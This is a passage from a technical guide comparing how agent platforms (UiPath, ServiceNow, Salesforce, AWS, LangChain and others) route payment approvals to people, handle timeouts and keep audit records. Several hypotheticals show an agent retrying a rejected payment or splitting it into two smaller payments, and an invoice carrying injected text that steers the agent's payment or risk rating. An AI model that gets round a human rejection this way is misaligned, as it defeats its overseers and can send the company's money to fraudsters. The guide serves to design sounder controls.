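If a rejection leads to "Continue", the agent can use the deputy's reason to draft a letter to the supplier or look for the correct account, but it can also retry the payment. With a prompt-triggered request, the model receives the rejection only as information and can still call the payment tool. A guardrail on that tool would stop a second attempt at $7,200 but not two payments of $3,600.

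"End" is safer for a rejected payment, since the agent can't make another tool call in that run. A person or a later workflow step then has to handle any follow-up, such as telephoning the supplier. If the agent is to make the payment itself, the approval button needs "Continue", because "End" would stop the agent before it paid.

### Reusing an earlier answer

On 19 August 2026, UiPath introduced agent memory as a preview. One part of it, escalation memory, can answer a request without asking anyone. According to UiPath's *Agent memory*, when a person resolves a task, the system stores the form's inputs, the person's comment and the outcome. Before the agent sends the same kind of request again, it searches for a similar case. If the best match is similar enough, the agent applies the old outcome and continues.

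This turns an ordinary decision into a standing approval. The deputy may think she is approving one invoice when her answer will also release later ones. In an earlier version, which UiPath described in December 2025, the person resolving a task could choose not to store the answer. The current description doesn't mention that option.

The builder sets how similar two cases must be and which fields count. UiPath's *Configuring agent memory* explains that each field has a weight and that the weights add up to 100%. UiPath doesn't publish the formula, but a simple weighted average shows the difficulty. Suppose the supplier's name counts for 60%, the amount for 20% and the account number for 20%. A new invoice has the same supplier and amount as one the manager approved last month, but a different account. Even if the two account numbers score zero for similarity, the total is

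0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

With a threshold of 0.75, the system would reuse the approval and miss the one detail that made the deputy reject the invoice. After her rejection, the agent could also wrongly reject a genuine invoice with the old account because it closely resembles the rejected one. The search returns only the closest case, so a contrary decision that ranks just below it has no effect.

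Several agents can share stored answers, so an approval given to one agent can affect another. UiPath describes no expiry date, maximum amount or limit on how often an agent can reuse an answer. Administrators can review, edit, disable, delete and export the stored answers, and builders can test whether a new case would match. The feature suits questions where an error is easy to correct, such as which department should pay for printing, but it is better to leave it off for payments.

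The records have a gap here as well. UiPath lists a stored answer's contents as the inputs, comment and outcome, but not the name of the person who gave the answer. Reusing an answer also doesn't create a new task in Action Center, so an auditor who looks only there would find no decision for the later invoice.

### What the audit page records

UiPath's *Audit logs* (December 2025) lists Action Center's audit records under the component "Actions" on the audit page of Orchestrator, UiPath's management console. It doesn't specify what each entry contains. Older UiPath documentation says that each entry shows the user, the type of action, the item concerned and the time, and that a button exports all entries to a file. The action types include "Assign" and "Unassign", which would help reconstruct how the invoice reached the deputy.

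That list contains neither "Approve" nor "Reject". The details behind an entry may include the decision, but UiPath's descriptions are unclear on this, so a company should test it with a rejected payment. As with Power Automate, it is safer to have the workflow save the deputy's reason in the supplier's file, which requires a field for it on the form.

UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails* describes how the agent's trace, a log of the steps in its run, shows which guardrail acted. Reconstructing why the agent proposed the payment may also require the model's prompts and outputs. New company-wide AI policies no longer save these for audit by default, according to Releasebot's *UiPath Release Notes* (2026).

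### Asking through Action Center from LangGraph

Companies that write their agents in code can use Action Center too. LangGraph, a code framework, pauses a run with a function called `interrupt` and leaves the routing to the developer. UiPath's *Human In The Loop*, a guide to its integration with LangChain, shows how the same function can create an Action Center task. For the invoice, the code could look like this:

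```python
if amount > 5000:
    task = interrupt(CreateEscalation(
        app_name="PaymentApproval",
        title="Pay Hartley Print",
        data={"amount": amount,
              "account_on_invoice": new_account,
              "account_on_file": old_account},
        recipient=TaskRecipient(
            type=TaskRecipientType.GROUP_NAME,
            value="Finance Approvers"),
    ))
    if task.action != "Approve":
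        return "not paid"
```

The threshold is now a line of code that runs whether or not the model follows its instructions. The form takes its values from the program's variables. If the payment uses the same variables, the deputy sees the amount and account that the bank will receive.

The recipient can be a person or a group, but the integration doesn't offer workload, rotation or inference as recipient types. A developer who needs them could have a UiPath workflow create and assign the task, perhaps with a timer, and then use `WaitEscalation` to pause the code until someone resolves it.

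The similar command `CreateTask` is a poor choice for approvals because it returns the fields the form writes back, but not the button the person clicked. If the form returns no fields, the code receives only a status such as "completed", which a developer could mistake for an approval even if the deputy clicked "Reject". `CreateEscalation` returns the whole task, including the button clicked. It also returns the task if somebody deletes it during the wait, so code that pays only after an explicit "Approve" leaves the invoice unpaid.

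## ServiceNow and Salesforce: approvals kept as database records

ServiceNow sells software for help desks and other internal services, and Salesforce sells software for managing customers. Both store work as records in database tables. An approval is also a record, linked to the purchase, sale or payment it concerns. Because the record doesn't depend on a running program or an open chat, it can wait while a manager is on leave, and an auditor can search for it a year later. ServiceNow also uses the word "approval" for a second, very different control, a confirmation inside the agent's conversation.

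### Supervised and autonomous tools

ServiceNow's customers build agents in AI Agent Studio and choose an execution mode for each tool they add. According to ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* (31 July 2025), a supervised tool needs input from a person while it runs, and an autonomous tool doesn't. Only users with the AI agent administrator role can add the tool and set its mode. *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (10 September 2026) describes the same setting and suggests supervised mode for agents that can take sensitive or critical actions.

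Like GitLab's tool rules, the mode applies to the whole tool, whatever the amount. *AI Agent tools*, a guide by Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes the choice as whether to ask the user for permission. The user is whoever is talking to the agent and may be an accounts clerk. The form for a tool that changes records has no field for a named approver, an amount or a deadline.

When a new record triggers an agent automatically, the agent has no user to ask. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (11 September 2025) explains that the agent runs in a system session, without a person in the conversation. An agent that starts whenever an invoice arrives would run this way. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* say that the details of a workflow run on a form include who is supervising it, but they don't explain how a triggered agent would get a supervisor.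 A company should test this before it relies on supervised mode for payments.

An administrator can also override the confirmations by turning on a system property. According to ServiceNow, the property is off by default and, when on, makes agentic workflows (tasks that one or more agents carry out) run fully autonomously, even if some of their tools are supervised. The tool's form might still show "Supervised" while the property is on, so anyone checking the gate needs to look at both the form and the property.

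A confirmation leaves traces in the agent's tables, which include one for messages and one for tool executions. Entries in the tool execution table expire after 13 months. ServiceNow records an agent's transactions under the agent's own name, according to its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* for the earlier Yokohama release. An auditor would probably have to read the conversation to find out who confirmed a payment.

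### What the agent may do after a yes

A user's approval in the chat doesn't give the agent new permissions. An access control list (ACL) names the roles a user needs to start an agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (26 May 2026) describes this as a common source of confusion.

The agent's permissions come from the identity it runs under. By default this is a "dynamic user", which means the agent takes on the roles of the person who started it. Administrators can narrow these roles with a list, a control called role masking. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (10 September 2026), the agent then gets only the user's roles that are on the list.

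Suppose the clerk can read invoices, create payments and view salaries, and the list allows reading invoices, creating payments and editing suppliers. The agent can read invoices and create payments, but it can't view salaries, which the list omits, or edit suppliers, which the clerk can't do. ServiceNow checks the workflow first, then the agent, then the tool, and a mask at any level can only remove roles.

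The alternative is an "AI user", an account with fixed roles that role masking doesn't affect. It is meant for agents that need more privileges than the people who start them. With an AI user, the clerk could confirm a payment that her own account isn't allowed to make, whereas a dynamic user limits her to approving what she could have done herself. ServiceNow says that tools always run as dynamic users, but a tool takes its identity from the agent that calls it, so the AI user's extra roles still apply.

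ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (12 March 2026) warns that agents inherit all of a user's roles unless an administrator has enabled role masking. Even a careful mask doesn't replace the $5,000 threshold, because it lists roles, not amounts.

### The older approval engine

A company that needs approval from someone other than the person in the chat can use the engine ServiceNow built for incidents, change requests and orders. In Workflow Studio, where customers build flows, a step called "Ask for Approval" creates records in an approvals table. According to ServiceNow's *Ask for Approval action* (15 August 2025), the builder can choose users and groups as approvers or take a person from a field in the record. The builder can require agreement from any one approver, all of them, a set number or a percentage. If the builder allows manual approvers, someone can add a deputy to an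 open request by hand.

An agent can use this engine because its tools can include flows. As with Microsoft's agent flows, the approval should go inside the only tool that can pay. Chen notes that agent tools accept and return only text, so the flow has to convert the amount to a number before comparing it with 5,000. Software usually compares text character by character, so "10000" would count as less than "5000" and a $10,000 payment would be treated as below the threshold.

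The engine can approve, reject or cancel a request that is still unanswered at its due date. In ServiceNow's own example, a flow asks a manager about an incident, waits one business day, and approves the request if the manager hasn't answered. ServiceNow's *Ask for Approval step* (12 March 2026) still lists automatic approval among the features. With the example's settings, the $7,200 would go to the changed account after one business day if nobody answered the request.

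By default, the step also creates requests for people whose accounts are inactive, so that a flow keeps working when somebody leaves. If the step is also set to approve requests automatically at the due date, the flow could release every large payment, one business day late, after the finance manager leaves.

None of the three outcomes passes the request to someone else. To escalate, the builder can have the first request cancel after a day and add a second "Ask for Approval" step for the deputy. The first request then needs a rejection rule as well as an approval rule. Without a rejection rule, ServiceNow returns "canceled" whenever the expected approval doesn't come, so the flow could treat the manager's rejection as a timeout and send the request to the deputy. The flow should pay only if the result is "approved", since other possible results include "skipped" and "no longer required".

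The first request for the invoice goes to the finance manager and is canceled after one business day. The second goes to the deputy, who rejects the payment, and the flow ends without paying. If the builder has chosen a field for comments, her reason stays with the payment record.

The approval records may not show this sequence clearly. *Ask For Approval Action*, a post on ServiceNow's user forum, describes a customer's requests that were set to reject at the due date but were marked "No Longer Required" instead. In *Time out using ASK for Approval Due date*, Gezahegn reports that requests stayed at "Requested", and another user replied that the timeout controls the flow without updating the approval record. These are individual reports, but the behaviour is easy to test. If a company's records behave this way, a search for rejected payments will miss those that timed out, and a manager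 may answer a request whose flow has already ended, as in Power Automate.

An "approval assistance" agent now also lets approvers see and approve their pending requests in a chat. The deputy should still open the invoice, because a model's summary of the request could leave out the bank details.

### Salesforce's stages and steps

Salesforce introduced flow approval processes in its Spring '25 release. An administrator builds one from stages that contain steps (Doroftei, *Salesforce Flow Approval Processes*, updated 30 April 2026). An approval step shows a person a form and pauses until they respond. A background step runs an automatic flow, for example to save the decision to the record. Between stages, a decision element determines the next stage from the record's data.

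The approver can be a user, a group, a queue (a shared list of work) or a person the process looks up, such as the manager of the record's owner. In Doroftei's example, a sale under 500,000 needs only the direct manager's approval. Above that amount, the manager can reject the sale outright, but approval also requires a second person. The step can lock the record while it waits, which helps keep the amount from changing before the decision.

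Moving an approval process from a test system to the live one can break the routing. A reader of Doroftei's guide reports that an approval step stores the approver's exact username, which differs between the two systems, so Salesforce can't find the approver.

Since the Winter '26 release, administrators can let other staff, such as a sales operations team, edit some approval processes. These editors must submit their changes to an approver, so a higher threshold, for example, needs a second person's agreement before it takes effect.

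### How an agent's payment enters the process

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents. How one of its agents would submit a payment for approval depends on the type of process. A record-triggered process starts when a record is created or updated, so if the agent creates a payment record, the process starts even if the model overlooks an instruction to ask for approval. An autolaunched process starts from another process or a button, so the agent would have to call a flow that launches it. That flow must also supply the submitter, and another of Doroftei's readers got an error because theirs didn't. Both routes are inferred from how the process types work, so a company should test them with its own agent.

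According to Salesforce's *ApprovalSubmission*, which describes the record for a request, the submitter has to be a user. An agent is therefore easier to trace if it has its own account, because proposals it makes under the clerk's account look like hers. The choice of account can also affect routing. If the agent's account owns the payment records and requests go to the owner's manager, someone needs to have entered a manager for that account.

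Salesforce's *ApprovalSubmissionDetail* lists "Agent" as a channel, available only with the company's IT service management product. The actions in that record are reviewing, reassigning, recalling, overriding and cancelling, so "Agent" seems to mean that someone took one of these actions through an agent, not that an agent proposed the payment.

### The rejected payment in the database

Suppose the finance manager receives the request, an administrator reassigns it to the deputy after a day, and the deputy rejects it. Salesforce would store this history in several objects (its name for tables).

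| Object | What it would hold for the $7,200 payment |
|---|---|
| Approval Submission | A link to the payment record, the agent's account as submitter, any comment made on submission, and the status "Rejected" |
| Approval Work Item | The deputy as assignee and reviewer, the time of her decision, her comment about the account number, and the status "Rejected" |
| Approval Submission Detail, for the reassignment | The action "Reassign", the administrator who did it, and the manager's user ID |
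| Approval Submission Detail, for the decision | The action "Review", the deputy's role as assignee, and the channel she used, such as email or Slack |
| Flow Orchestration Log | Probably the progress of the process through its stages and steps |

The last row is a guess based on the log's name, because Salesforce's *Flow Approval Process and Advanced Approvals Data Model* lists the log without describing it. If the deputy were already the manager's delegate, she could answer without a reassignment, and the detail record would give her role as "Delegate".

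The submission, detail and work item objects have no standard field for the amount or the bank account. They link to the payment record, which can change. If someone later corrects the account number, the rejected request will point to a payment with the right number, and the deputy's reason for rejecting it will look mistaken. A background step could copy both account numbers to a separate record before the request goes out. The status "Approved" shows only the decision, so the company needs another record to show that the bank made the payment.

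With the extra feature Advanced Approvals, Salesforce can automatically approve a request based on an earlier one. This is a standing approval like UiPath's escalation memory, but it leaves a better audit trail. A field on Salesforce's *ApprovalWorkItem* links the new decision to the old work item, where an auditor can see who reviewed the earlier request. The field descriptions don't cover how similar the two requests must be, so a company should test whether a changed bank account prevents the automatic approval.

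### When nobody answers, or the answer skips a step

A work item has no field for a due date, and its possible statuses don't include "Expired". Unless the company builds a way to handle delays, an unanswered item presumably stays "Assigned" and the supplier isn't paid. Approvers and administrators can reassign items from a list. One of Doroftei's readers asked whether a scheduled program could reject old requests, as it could with Salesforce's classic approvals.

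A standard Salesforce action for reviewing work items appears to let code approve or reject Flow Orchestration approval steps. The action works on items that are still "Assigned", and the caller must be the assignee, a delegate or someone with a higher role, according to a post on Salesforce's user forum, *Programmatically Approving/Rejecting Flow Orchestration Approval Steps (and why ConnectApi.FlowApprovalProcesses won't work)*.

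The post also describes how this action can skip a second approval, using the example of a phone approval screen that called it. Salesforce's normal button runs a whole flow, which in this case updated the sale and sent a Slack message before completing the item. The action only completed the item, so the next decision element read an old value. Salesforce never created the request for the following stage, but the process still ended with the status "Completed". A large payment could therefore go out with one approval where the policy requires two. The post's fix is to update the record before calling the action. A scheduled program that rejects old requests would need to do the same.

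The users first tried a different interface, which offered only "Recall" for approval steps of this kind, even to the assigned approver. According to the users, Salesforce Support confirmed the limitation and tracks it as known issue W-23702762.

Recalling a request withdraws it and cancels its open work items. Salesforce's *Recall Approval Submission Action* requires the caller to be the submitter and to have the Approval Admin permission, and it works only while the request is in progress or suspended. An agent that submits payments has little need for that permission, and without it the agent can't use this action to withdraw a payment the deputy is examining.

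### Who can change the records

For the submission, detail and work item objects, Salesforce lists a call for updating records but none for deleting them. It also lists a call for finding deleted records, so deletion may be possible another way. Editable fields include the status, comments, reviewer and review date. Someone with edit access could replace the deputy's name with the manager's or change "Rejected" to "Approved".

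Salesforce's older approval records were stricter. Salesforce's *ProcessInstanceStep*, which describes a step in a classic approval, lists calls for reading the record but none for updating it. Custom programs can extend edit access to more users. Nebula Consulting's *Recall Flow Approval Processes with Apex and Flows* notes that users who recall requests through such a program need permission to edit fields on submissions and work items. Salesforce can keep a history of changes, but only for fields the company chooses to track. For payments, these should include at least the status, reviewer and comments.

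In ServiceNow, anyone with the AI agent administrator role can update and delete the agent application's records. The person who decides whether a payment tool is supervised may therefore also be able to delete the evidence of what the tool did.

Approvers can also break the process by changing an answer. *Approver changing answer breaks the approval process*, by ed475, describes a change request that got stuck this way, with its approvals and flow marked as completed. In February 2026, ed475 traced the fault to changes from "approved" to "not yet requested" or "cancelled" and added a rule that blocks both. A company that pays invoices through this engine could go further and lock every answer once it is given. To protect the deputy's rejection from administrators as well, the company would have to copy each decision to a system they can't edit.

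## AWS: pausing a workflow until a person answers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells components that companies use to build their own approval systems. Its workflow service, Step Functions, implements an approval as a pause in a running workflow, whereas ServiceNow and Salesforce store it as a database record. Step Functions can hold a payment for up to a year, but the company has to supply the screen, the list of approvers and the rule for finding a deputy.

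A workflow consists of steps, which AWS calls states, and the developer specifies which state follows which. One state might compare the payment amount with 5,000, and another might make the payment. As with Microsoft's agent flows, the workflow protects payments only if the agent has no other way to pay.

### The callback token

To wait for a person, the workflow uses a callback, which AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* explains. For the invoice, it works like this:

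1. The workflow reaches the approval state. Step Functions generates a token, a random string that identifies this one pause.
2. The workflow sends the token to an approval application, together with the amount and both account numbers, and stops.
3. The application shows the request to the finance manager, who approves or rejects it.
4. The application returns the token with one of two commands, `SendTaskSuccess` or `SendTaskFailure`, and the workflow continues.

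In AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the company's guidance on building agents, the application holds the credentials and returns the token to Step Functions for the manager, so she never deals with the service directly.

A workflow can wait up to a year, compared with about a month in Power Automate, and AWS doesn't charge extra for the wait. Only "Standard" workflows, not "Express" ones, can wait this way. The application must use the same AWS account as the workflow when it returns the token, which matters if the finance department has its own account.

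In AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, a tutorial with complete code, approvals and rejections both come back through `SendTaskSuccess`, so "success" means only that an answer has arrived. The decision is in a line of text, which the next state checks to choose a branch. If a developer building an invoice workflow left out that state and went straight to payment, the workflow would pay rejected invoices too.

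The tutorial shows the mechanism well, but its code isn't safe for payments. It emails two links, "Approve" and "Reject", and anyone who has a link can use it without logging in. Some mail filters open links to check them for malware, which could be enough to approve a payment. The email gives the name of the workflow run but no details of the action to be approved.

AWS recommends much more in its security guidance. The system should store the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences before it notifies anyone. Reviewers should see all this on the login-protected screen where they decide. For people who answer by email, AWS suggests short-lived links to the stored details. But on its news blog, AWS recommends that approval links last longer than these, because the approver may be on vacation. If one email contains both, the approver could return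 to find that the "Approve" link still works but the link to the evidence has expired. The login-protected screen avoids this problem.

### From the manager to the deputy to a block

Three settings determine what happens if nobody returns the token.

`TimeoutSeconds` sets the longest time a state may take. According to AWS's *Task workflow state*, the default is 99,999,999 seconds, or a little over three years. A run can last at most one year, so unless someone sets a shorter timeout, an unanswered request waits until the run reaches that limit.

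`HeartbeatSeconds` is the longest permitted gap between signals from the program that holds the token. Each signal resets the clock (AWS, *SendTaskHeartbeat*). In an approval, a signal shows that the application is running, not that the manager has seen the request. A company could have the application send a signal every hour, allow gaps of up to two hours, and set the timeout to one day, so that it notices a crashed application after two hours and an absent manager after a day. If the application sends no signals, the setting acts as a deadline. AWS's callback example sets it to 600 seconds, so a developer who copies it gives the manager ten minutes to respond.

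`Catch` lists errors and the state that should follow each one. An expired wait produces the error `States.Timeout`. If `Catch` has no matching entry, the whole run fails. No money is sent, but the deputy never receives the request.

In words, a workflow that tries the deputy and then blocks the payment could look like this:

1. *Check the amount.* If it is over 5,000, go to "Ask the manager". Otherwise, go to "Pay".
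2. *Ask the manager.* Send her a token and wait 86,400 seconds, which is one day. If she approves, go to "Pay". If she rejects, go to "Record the rejection". If the wait times out, go to "Ask the deputy".
3. *Ask the deputy.* Send a new token and wait another day. Approval and rejection lead to the same states as before. If the wait times out, go to "Block".
4. *Block.* Record that nobody answered, notify the accounts department and end without paying.

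The manager is on leave, so the $7,200 payment goes to the deputy after a day. She sees the two account numbers and rejects the payment, and the workflow records her reason. Step Functions generates a new token after a timeout, so the manager presumably can't use the old request after returning from leave. The developer should test this, because a late approval can cause trouble in other systems.

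AWS's *Handling errors in Step Functions workflows* describes rules that can break this sequence:

- **Wildcards.** `States.TaskFailed` matches almost any error, but not a timeout, so a `Catch` with only this entry never reaches the deputy. `States.ALL` does match timeouts. However, it also matches a rejection that the application returns through `SendTaskFailure`, and the deputy would then receive payments that the manager had already rejected.
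- **Retries.** If a state has a retry rule that covers timeouts, Step Functions applies it before `Catch`. The default is three retries, so the manager would get four requests, each open for a day, before the deputy got one.
- **Lost details.** In workflows that use JSONPath, one of two ways to pass data between states, `Catch` by default replaces the state's data with the error message. The deputy's request would then lack the amount and both account numbers. The developer can keep them with a setting called `ResultPath`.
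- **Limits on the whole run.** `Catch` can't handle the timeout of an entire workflow from inside it. The tutorial has this weakness, because it gives the whole run one hour and sets no limit on the approval itself. A parent workflow can respond to the failure, but it receives `States.TaskFailed` instead of `States.Timeout`.

The timers also count weekends. A request sent at 4 p.m. on Friday would go to the deputy on Saturday and be blocked on Sunday, before either of them was back at work. The `TimeoutSecondsPath` setting lets the workflow read the time limit from its own data, so an earlier state can calculate the seconds until the end of the next working day.

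### Agents that pause inside an application

Bedrock, AWS's service for using language models, has included an agent builder since November 2023. A developer can turn on "user confirmation" for a function. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, Bedrock then returns the function's details to the calling application, which is the company's own program, before the agent calls the function. The application asks the user to confirm or deny the call and sends the answer back. AWS recommends this as protection against prompt injection, such as an instruction in an invoice to pay a different account.

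"Return of control" applies to a whole group of functions and hands the call itself to the application, which can then ask a person, check or change the values, or refuse the call. AWS considers both features better suited to cases where the application's user is also the approver. With return of control, though, a developer could have the application start a Step Functions workflow that asks the finance manager.

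In both cases, AWS leaves timeouts and escalation to the calling application. If a clerk closes the browser window without answering, the payment doesn't go out. But the application only reminds the clerk, asks a deputy or records what happened if the developer has written code for it.

AWS renamed this product Bedrock Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Accounts that used it in the previous 12 months can keep using it. The successor is AgentCore, whose "harness" is a ready-made agent that customers configure. Its equivalent of return of control is the inline function tool, which pauses the agent and returns the call to the company's program. AWS mentions no timeout for this pause either, so developers should plan for cases where nobody answers.

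Developers can also run their own agents on AgentCore Runtime. Such an agent can start a background task, acknowledge the request and wait hours for reviewers. Meanwhile, Runtime keeps checking that the agent responds, and the agent should report that it is healthy but busy. If waiting for a reviewer blocks the rest of the agent's code, the agent can't respond to these checks, and Runtime ends the session after 15 minutes. A developer could easily miss this fault if approvals during testing arrive within a minute. AWS expects the background task to wait for a Step Functions callback or something similar, so the Step Functions timeouts normally apply.

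Since June 2026, a Step Functions workflow has also been able to run an AgentCore harness as one of its steps, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. AWS's list of integrations shows no callback for AgentCore, so the approval has to be a separate step, as in the design UiPath recommends.

In May 2026, AWS added another kind of pause to AgentCore's gateway, the service through which agents reach their tools. A tool can now pause mid-call until the user answers a question, such as whether to proceed with a refund. The session that tracks the question lasts one hour by default and eight at most, so this pause is better suited to users who are available to answer than to approvers who may be away for days.

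### Risk tiers and fixed rules

AWS's security guidance sorts actions by risk. An agent may read data without approval, but low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean one or more reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of the reliability guidance, sets different thresholds. Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk ones run while an operator is informed, and only high-risk or irreversible ones wait for a person. The $7,200 payment waits for approval under both schemes. A correction to a supplier's phone number would need a reviewer under the security guidance but probably not under the reliability guidance. Unless a company chooses one scheme, its developers will follow whichever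 document they happen to read.

AWS suggests assessing risk by an action's circumstances as well as its type, including the time of day, recent anomalies and how often the agent makes similar requests. If an agent split a rejected $7,200 payment in two, a rule that adds up recent payments to the same supplier would hold the second half.

AWS doesn't want a language model to make the final decision on risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent. An invoice could contain a sentence describing the payment as routine, which might lead the model to underrate the risk. A model may suggest a risk level, but fixed rules have to check it and decide. HiveMQ, discussed below, gives a model more influence. One of its settings lets an action proceed without approval if the model's stated confidence is high enough.

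For enforcement, AWS recommends rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. AgentCore Policy, which has been generally available since March 2026, applies these rules at the gateway. The gateway checks each call before the tool runs, regardless of the agent's instructions. AWS doesn't explain how a Cedar rule would make a call wait for a person. The simplest design is probably a rule that forbids the agent to make large payments directly, so that the workflow with the approval state is the only way to make them.

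AWS cites its coding tool, Kiro, as an example of tiered oversight. Kiro has a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, and an autopilot mode with full autonomy. Each mode treats every action the same way, which is close to the uniform oversight that AWS warns against in the same document. Press reports have linked Kiro to an AWS outage.

### Limits on standing approvals

AWS accepts standing approvals, which it calls persistent trust grants, for routine operations. They move a person's judgment from each action to the moment of the grant, when the later actions don't exist yet. The security guidance therefore limits them in several ways:

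- Each grant covers a specific command, a specific form of its arguments, or a specific resource.
- High-risk operations are either ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals.
- The company can trace each grant and revoke it.
- Nobody issues a wildcard, a grant for all future operations of one type whatever their arguments.

The grant "Pay Hartley Print" would be too broad, because it covers any amount and any account. "Pay Hartley Print up to $200 a month, to the account on file, until 31 December" is narrower and would not cover the changed account. But AWS classes financial transactions as higher-risk operations, so even this grant would need regular reconfirmation, if the company allowed it at all. UiPath's escalation memory has no documented expiry date or maximum amount, so it would not meet these rules if a company used it for payments.

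### When silence should block and when it can approve

AWS's documents differ on what should happen when an approver doesn't respond. Under the security guidance, the request goes to other reviewers or to management, or the system falls back to a safe default, which typically means blocking the action. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* covers changes to the agents themselves, such as a new prompt. Under that guidance, a low-risk change may go ahead automatically if the approver doesn't respond, while a higher-risk one goes to a backup approver. AWS is concerned that people will abandon a change that waits for days, or find a way around the process.

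The difference is reasonable because a change to an agent has to pass automated tests before anyone sees it, and if quality drops afterwards, the company can restore the old version. A payment has no such test, and if it goes to a fraudster, the money may be gone for good. Automatic approval makes sense where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, as with a logging setting, but not for payments, deletions or emails to customers.

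AWS's tiers leave little room for approving a change automatically when nobody answers. Minor changes to wording or logging need only automated tests, so they don't wait for an approver. New tools need a colleague's review, and greater autonomy needs the agreement of a technical lead and a business owner. Raising the $5,000 threshold would belong in that top tier because it lets the agent make larger payments without approval. If that change were approved by default, the limit could rise while a manager was on holiday, without anyone having agreed to it.

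Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow*, a code sample for another AWS service, rejects a request if nobody decides within 24 hours. This is safe but crude for the invoice, because it never gives the deputy a chance to answer.

HiveMQ, whose software connects industrial machines, has a riskier default. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent performs every action without approval. If a company turns approval on and sets nothing else, the agent waits five minutes and then acts as if someone had approved. HiveMQ says the agent won't act without explicit approval in the "Controlled" lane, which is meant for important actions, but its order of precedence for timeout settings seems to apply the same automatic approval there unless the company changes it. A company should explicitly set the timeout action to "reject" and test the result.

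Blocking an unanswered request isn't always safe, either. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line after failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running. An unnecessary stop is expensive, but so are several hours of faulty products, so the company has to decide which to risk overnight.

Cloudflare offers a pause much like the Step Functions callback. Its *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a function, `waitForApproval`, that can pause a workflow for months without keeping the agent running. The sample code waits seven days for an answer. If none comes, it reports "escalating to manager" and ends with an error, without contacting a manager. Another sample schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24, but both only write a line to a log, so the developer has to add the actual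 messages.

### Who approved the payment?

Step Functions keeps a history of each run, but the history doesn't reliably identify the reviewer. A reviewer logs in to the approval application, which returns the task token with its own credentials, so every reviewer's answer reaches Step Functions from the same program. The application can include a name in the answer, but the history is only as accurate as the application. In AWS's tutorial, the name is the email address that someone entered when setting up the system. If a manager forwards the approval email and her deputy clicks "Reject", the history shows that the manager rejected the payment.

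Timeouts leave even less. AWS's *TaskTimedOutEventDetails* lists the service that the workflow called and the cause of the failure, but not the person who failed to answer. AWS therefore advises companies to have the approval application keep its own log. Applied to the invoice, AWS's recommended fields would contain the following:

| What to record | For the $7,200 payment |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's identity | The deputy, from her login |
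| Time of notification | One entry for the manager and one for the deputy |
| Time of response | When the deputy rejected the payment |
| Operation under review | The payment, with its amount and account number |
| Decision | Rejected |
| Reason | The account number differs from the one on file |
| Escalation | The manager's request timed out and went to the deputy |

AWS's list doesn't include whether the payment then ran. The Step Functions history can show this if the payment is one of the workflow's steps. An auditor can match the two logs more easily if the application saves the name of the run with each decision. The company has to turn on logging for the workflow to see the history in CloudWatch, AWS's service for storing and searching logs.

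A log also needs a way to record that nobody answered. HiveMQ recommends automatic rejection on timeout for actions that require a recorded human decision, because the log then shows a refusal. But no human made that refusal, and the next deputy might assume that a colleague had found something wrong with the invoice. Cloudflare's sample audit table has no proper way to record a timeout either, because it accepts only "approved" and "rejected" and requires the name of whoever decided. The "Approve" button on Cloudflare's sample screen also sends the name "admin", whoever clicks it. A company that adapts the sample should take the name from the user's login and add "expired" as a third result, with no reviewer.

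## LangChain: approval rules written in code

LangChain is an open-source library for building agents, made by a company of the same name. As on AWS, the developer has to build the approver's screen and the search for a deputy, but the gate is part of the agent's own program. The gate is middleware, code that runs between the model and its tools, and it can hold a payment based on its amount. If the developer makes certain documented mistakes, the agent can make a payment that the deputy has rejected or pay an invoice twice.

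A held payment goes through five steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call, such as `send_payment`.
2. The middleware looks the tool up in a list written by the developer and applies any rule attached to it.
3. If the rule matches, the middleware triggers an interrupt. LangGraph, the lower-level framework on which LangChain's agents run, saves the state of the run, and the run stops.
4. The developer's program shows the request to a person.
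5. The program calls the agent again with the person's decision. LangGraph loads the saved state, and the middleware runs the tool or skips it.

Each saved state is a checkpoint. The program finds it by its thread ID, which identifies the conversation or case. LangChain provides in-memory checkpoint storage for testing and recommends a database for production.

By default, a tool missing from the list in step 2 runs without approval, according to LangChain's Python reference page, *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*. If a developer adds a second tool, `send_instant_payment`, and forgets to list it, the agent can use it to pay any amount without approval. A short test at start-up can prevent this by blocking any agent that has an unlisted tool.

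### Four possible answers

The person can answer in up to four ways:

- **Approve** runs the call with the arguments the model proposed.
- **Edit** runs the call with arguments the person has changed.
- **Reject** skips the call and tells the model that a person refused it, with a reason if there is one.
- **Respond** also skips the call, but gives the model the person's text as the tool's result. It is meant for tools whose only purpose is to ask a person something.

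The deputy could use "edit" to replace the new account number with the old one and release the corrected payment. GitLab's "modify" button only sends comments back to the agent. After an edit, LangChain adds a note to the tool's result stating that a reviewer replaced the model's call and that the model should not repeat the original. LangChain still advises small edits, because a large change may lead the model to revise its approach and run the tool again.

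If the deputy rejects a call without giving a reason, the model receives a default instruction not to retry the same call unless the user asks. That doesn't rule out splitting a $7,200 payment into two of $3,600, so the deputy should write her own message saying that the agent must not pay any part of the invoice. The model may still not follow it, because the message is only text.

### A rule for payments over $5,000

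A developer can attach a `when` rule to a tool. The rule receives the proposed call and returns true to hold it or false to let it run. For the company's policy, it could look like this:

```python
def needs_approval(request: ToolCallRequest) -> bool:
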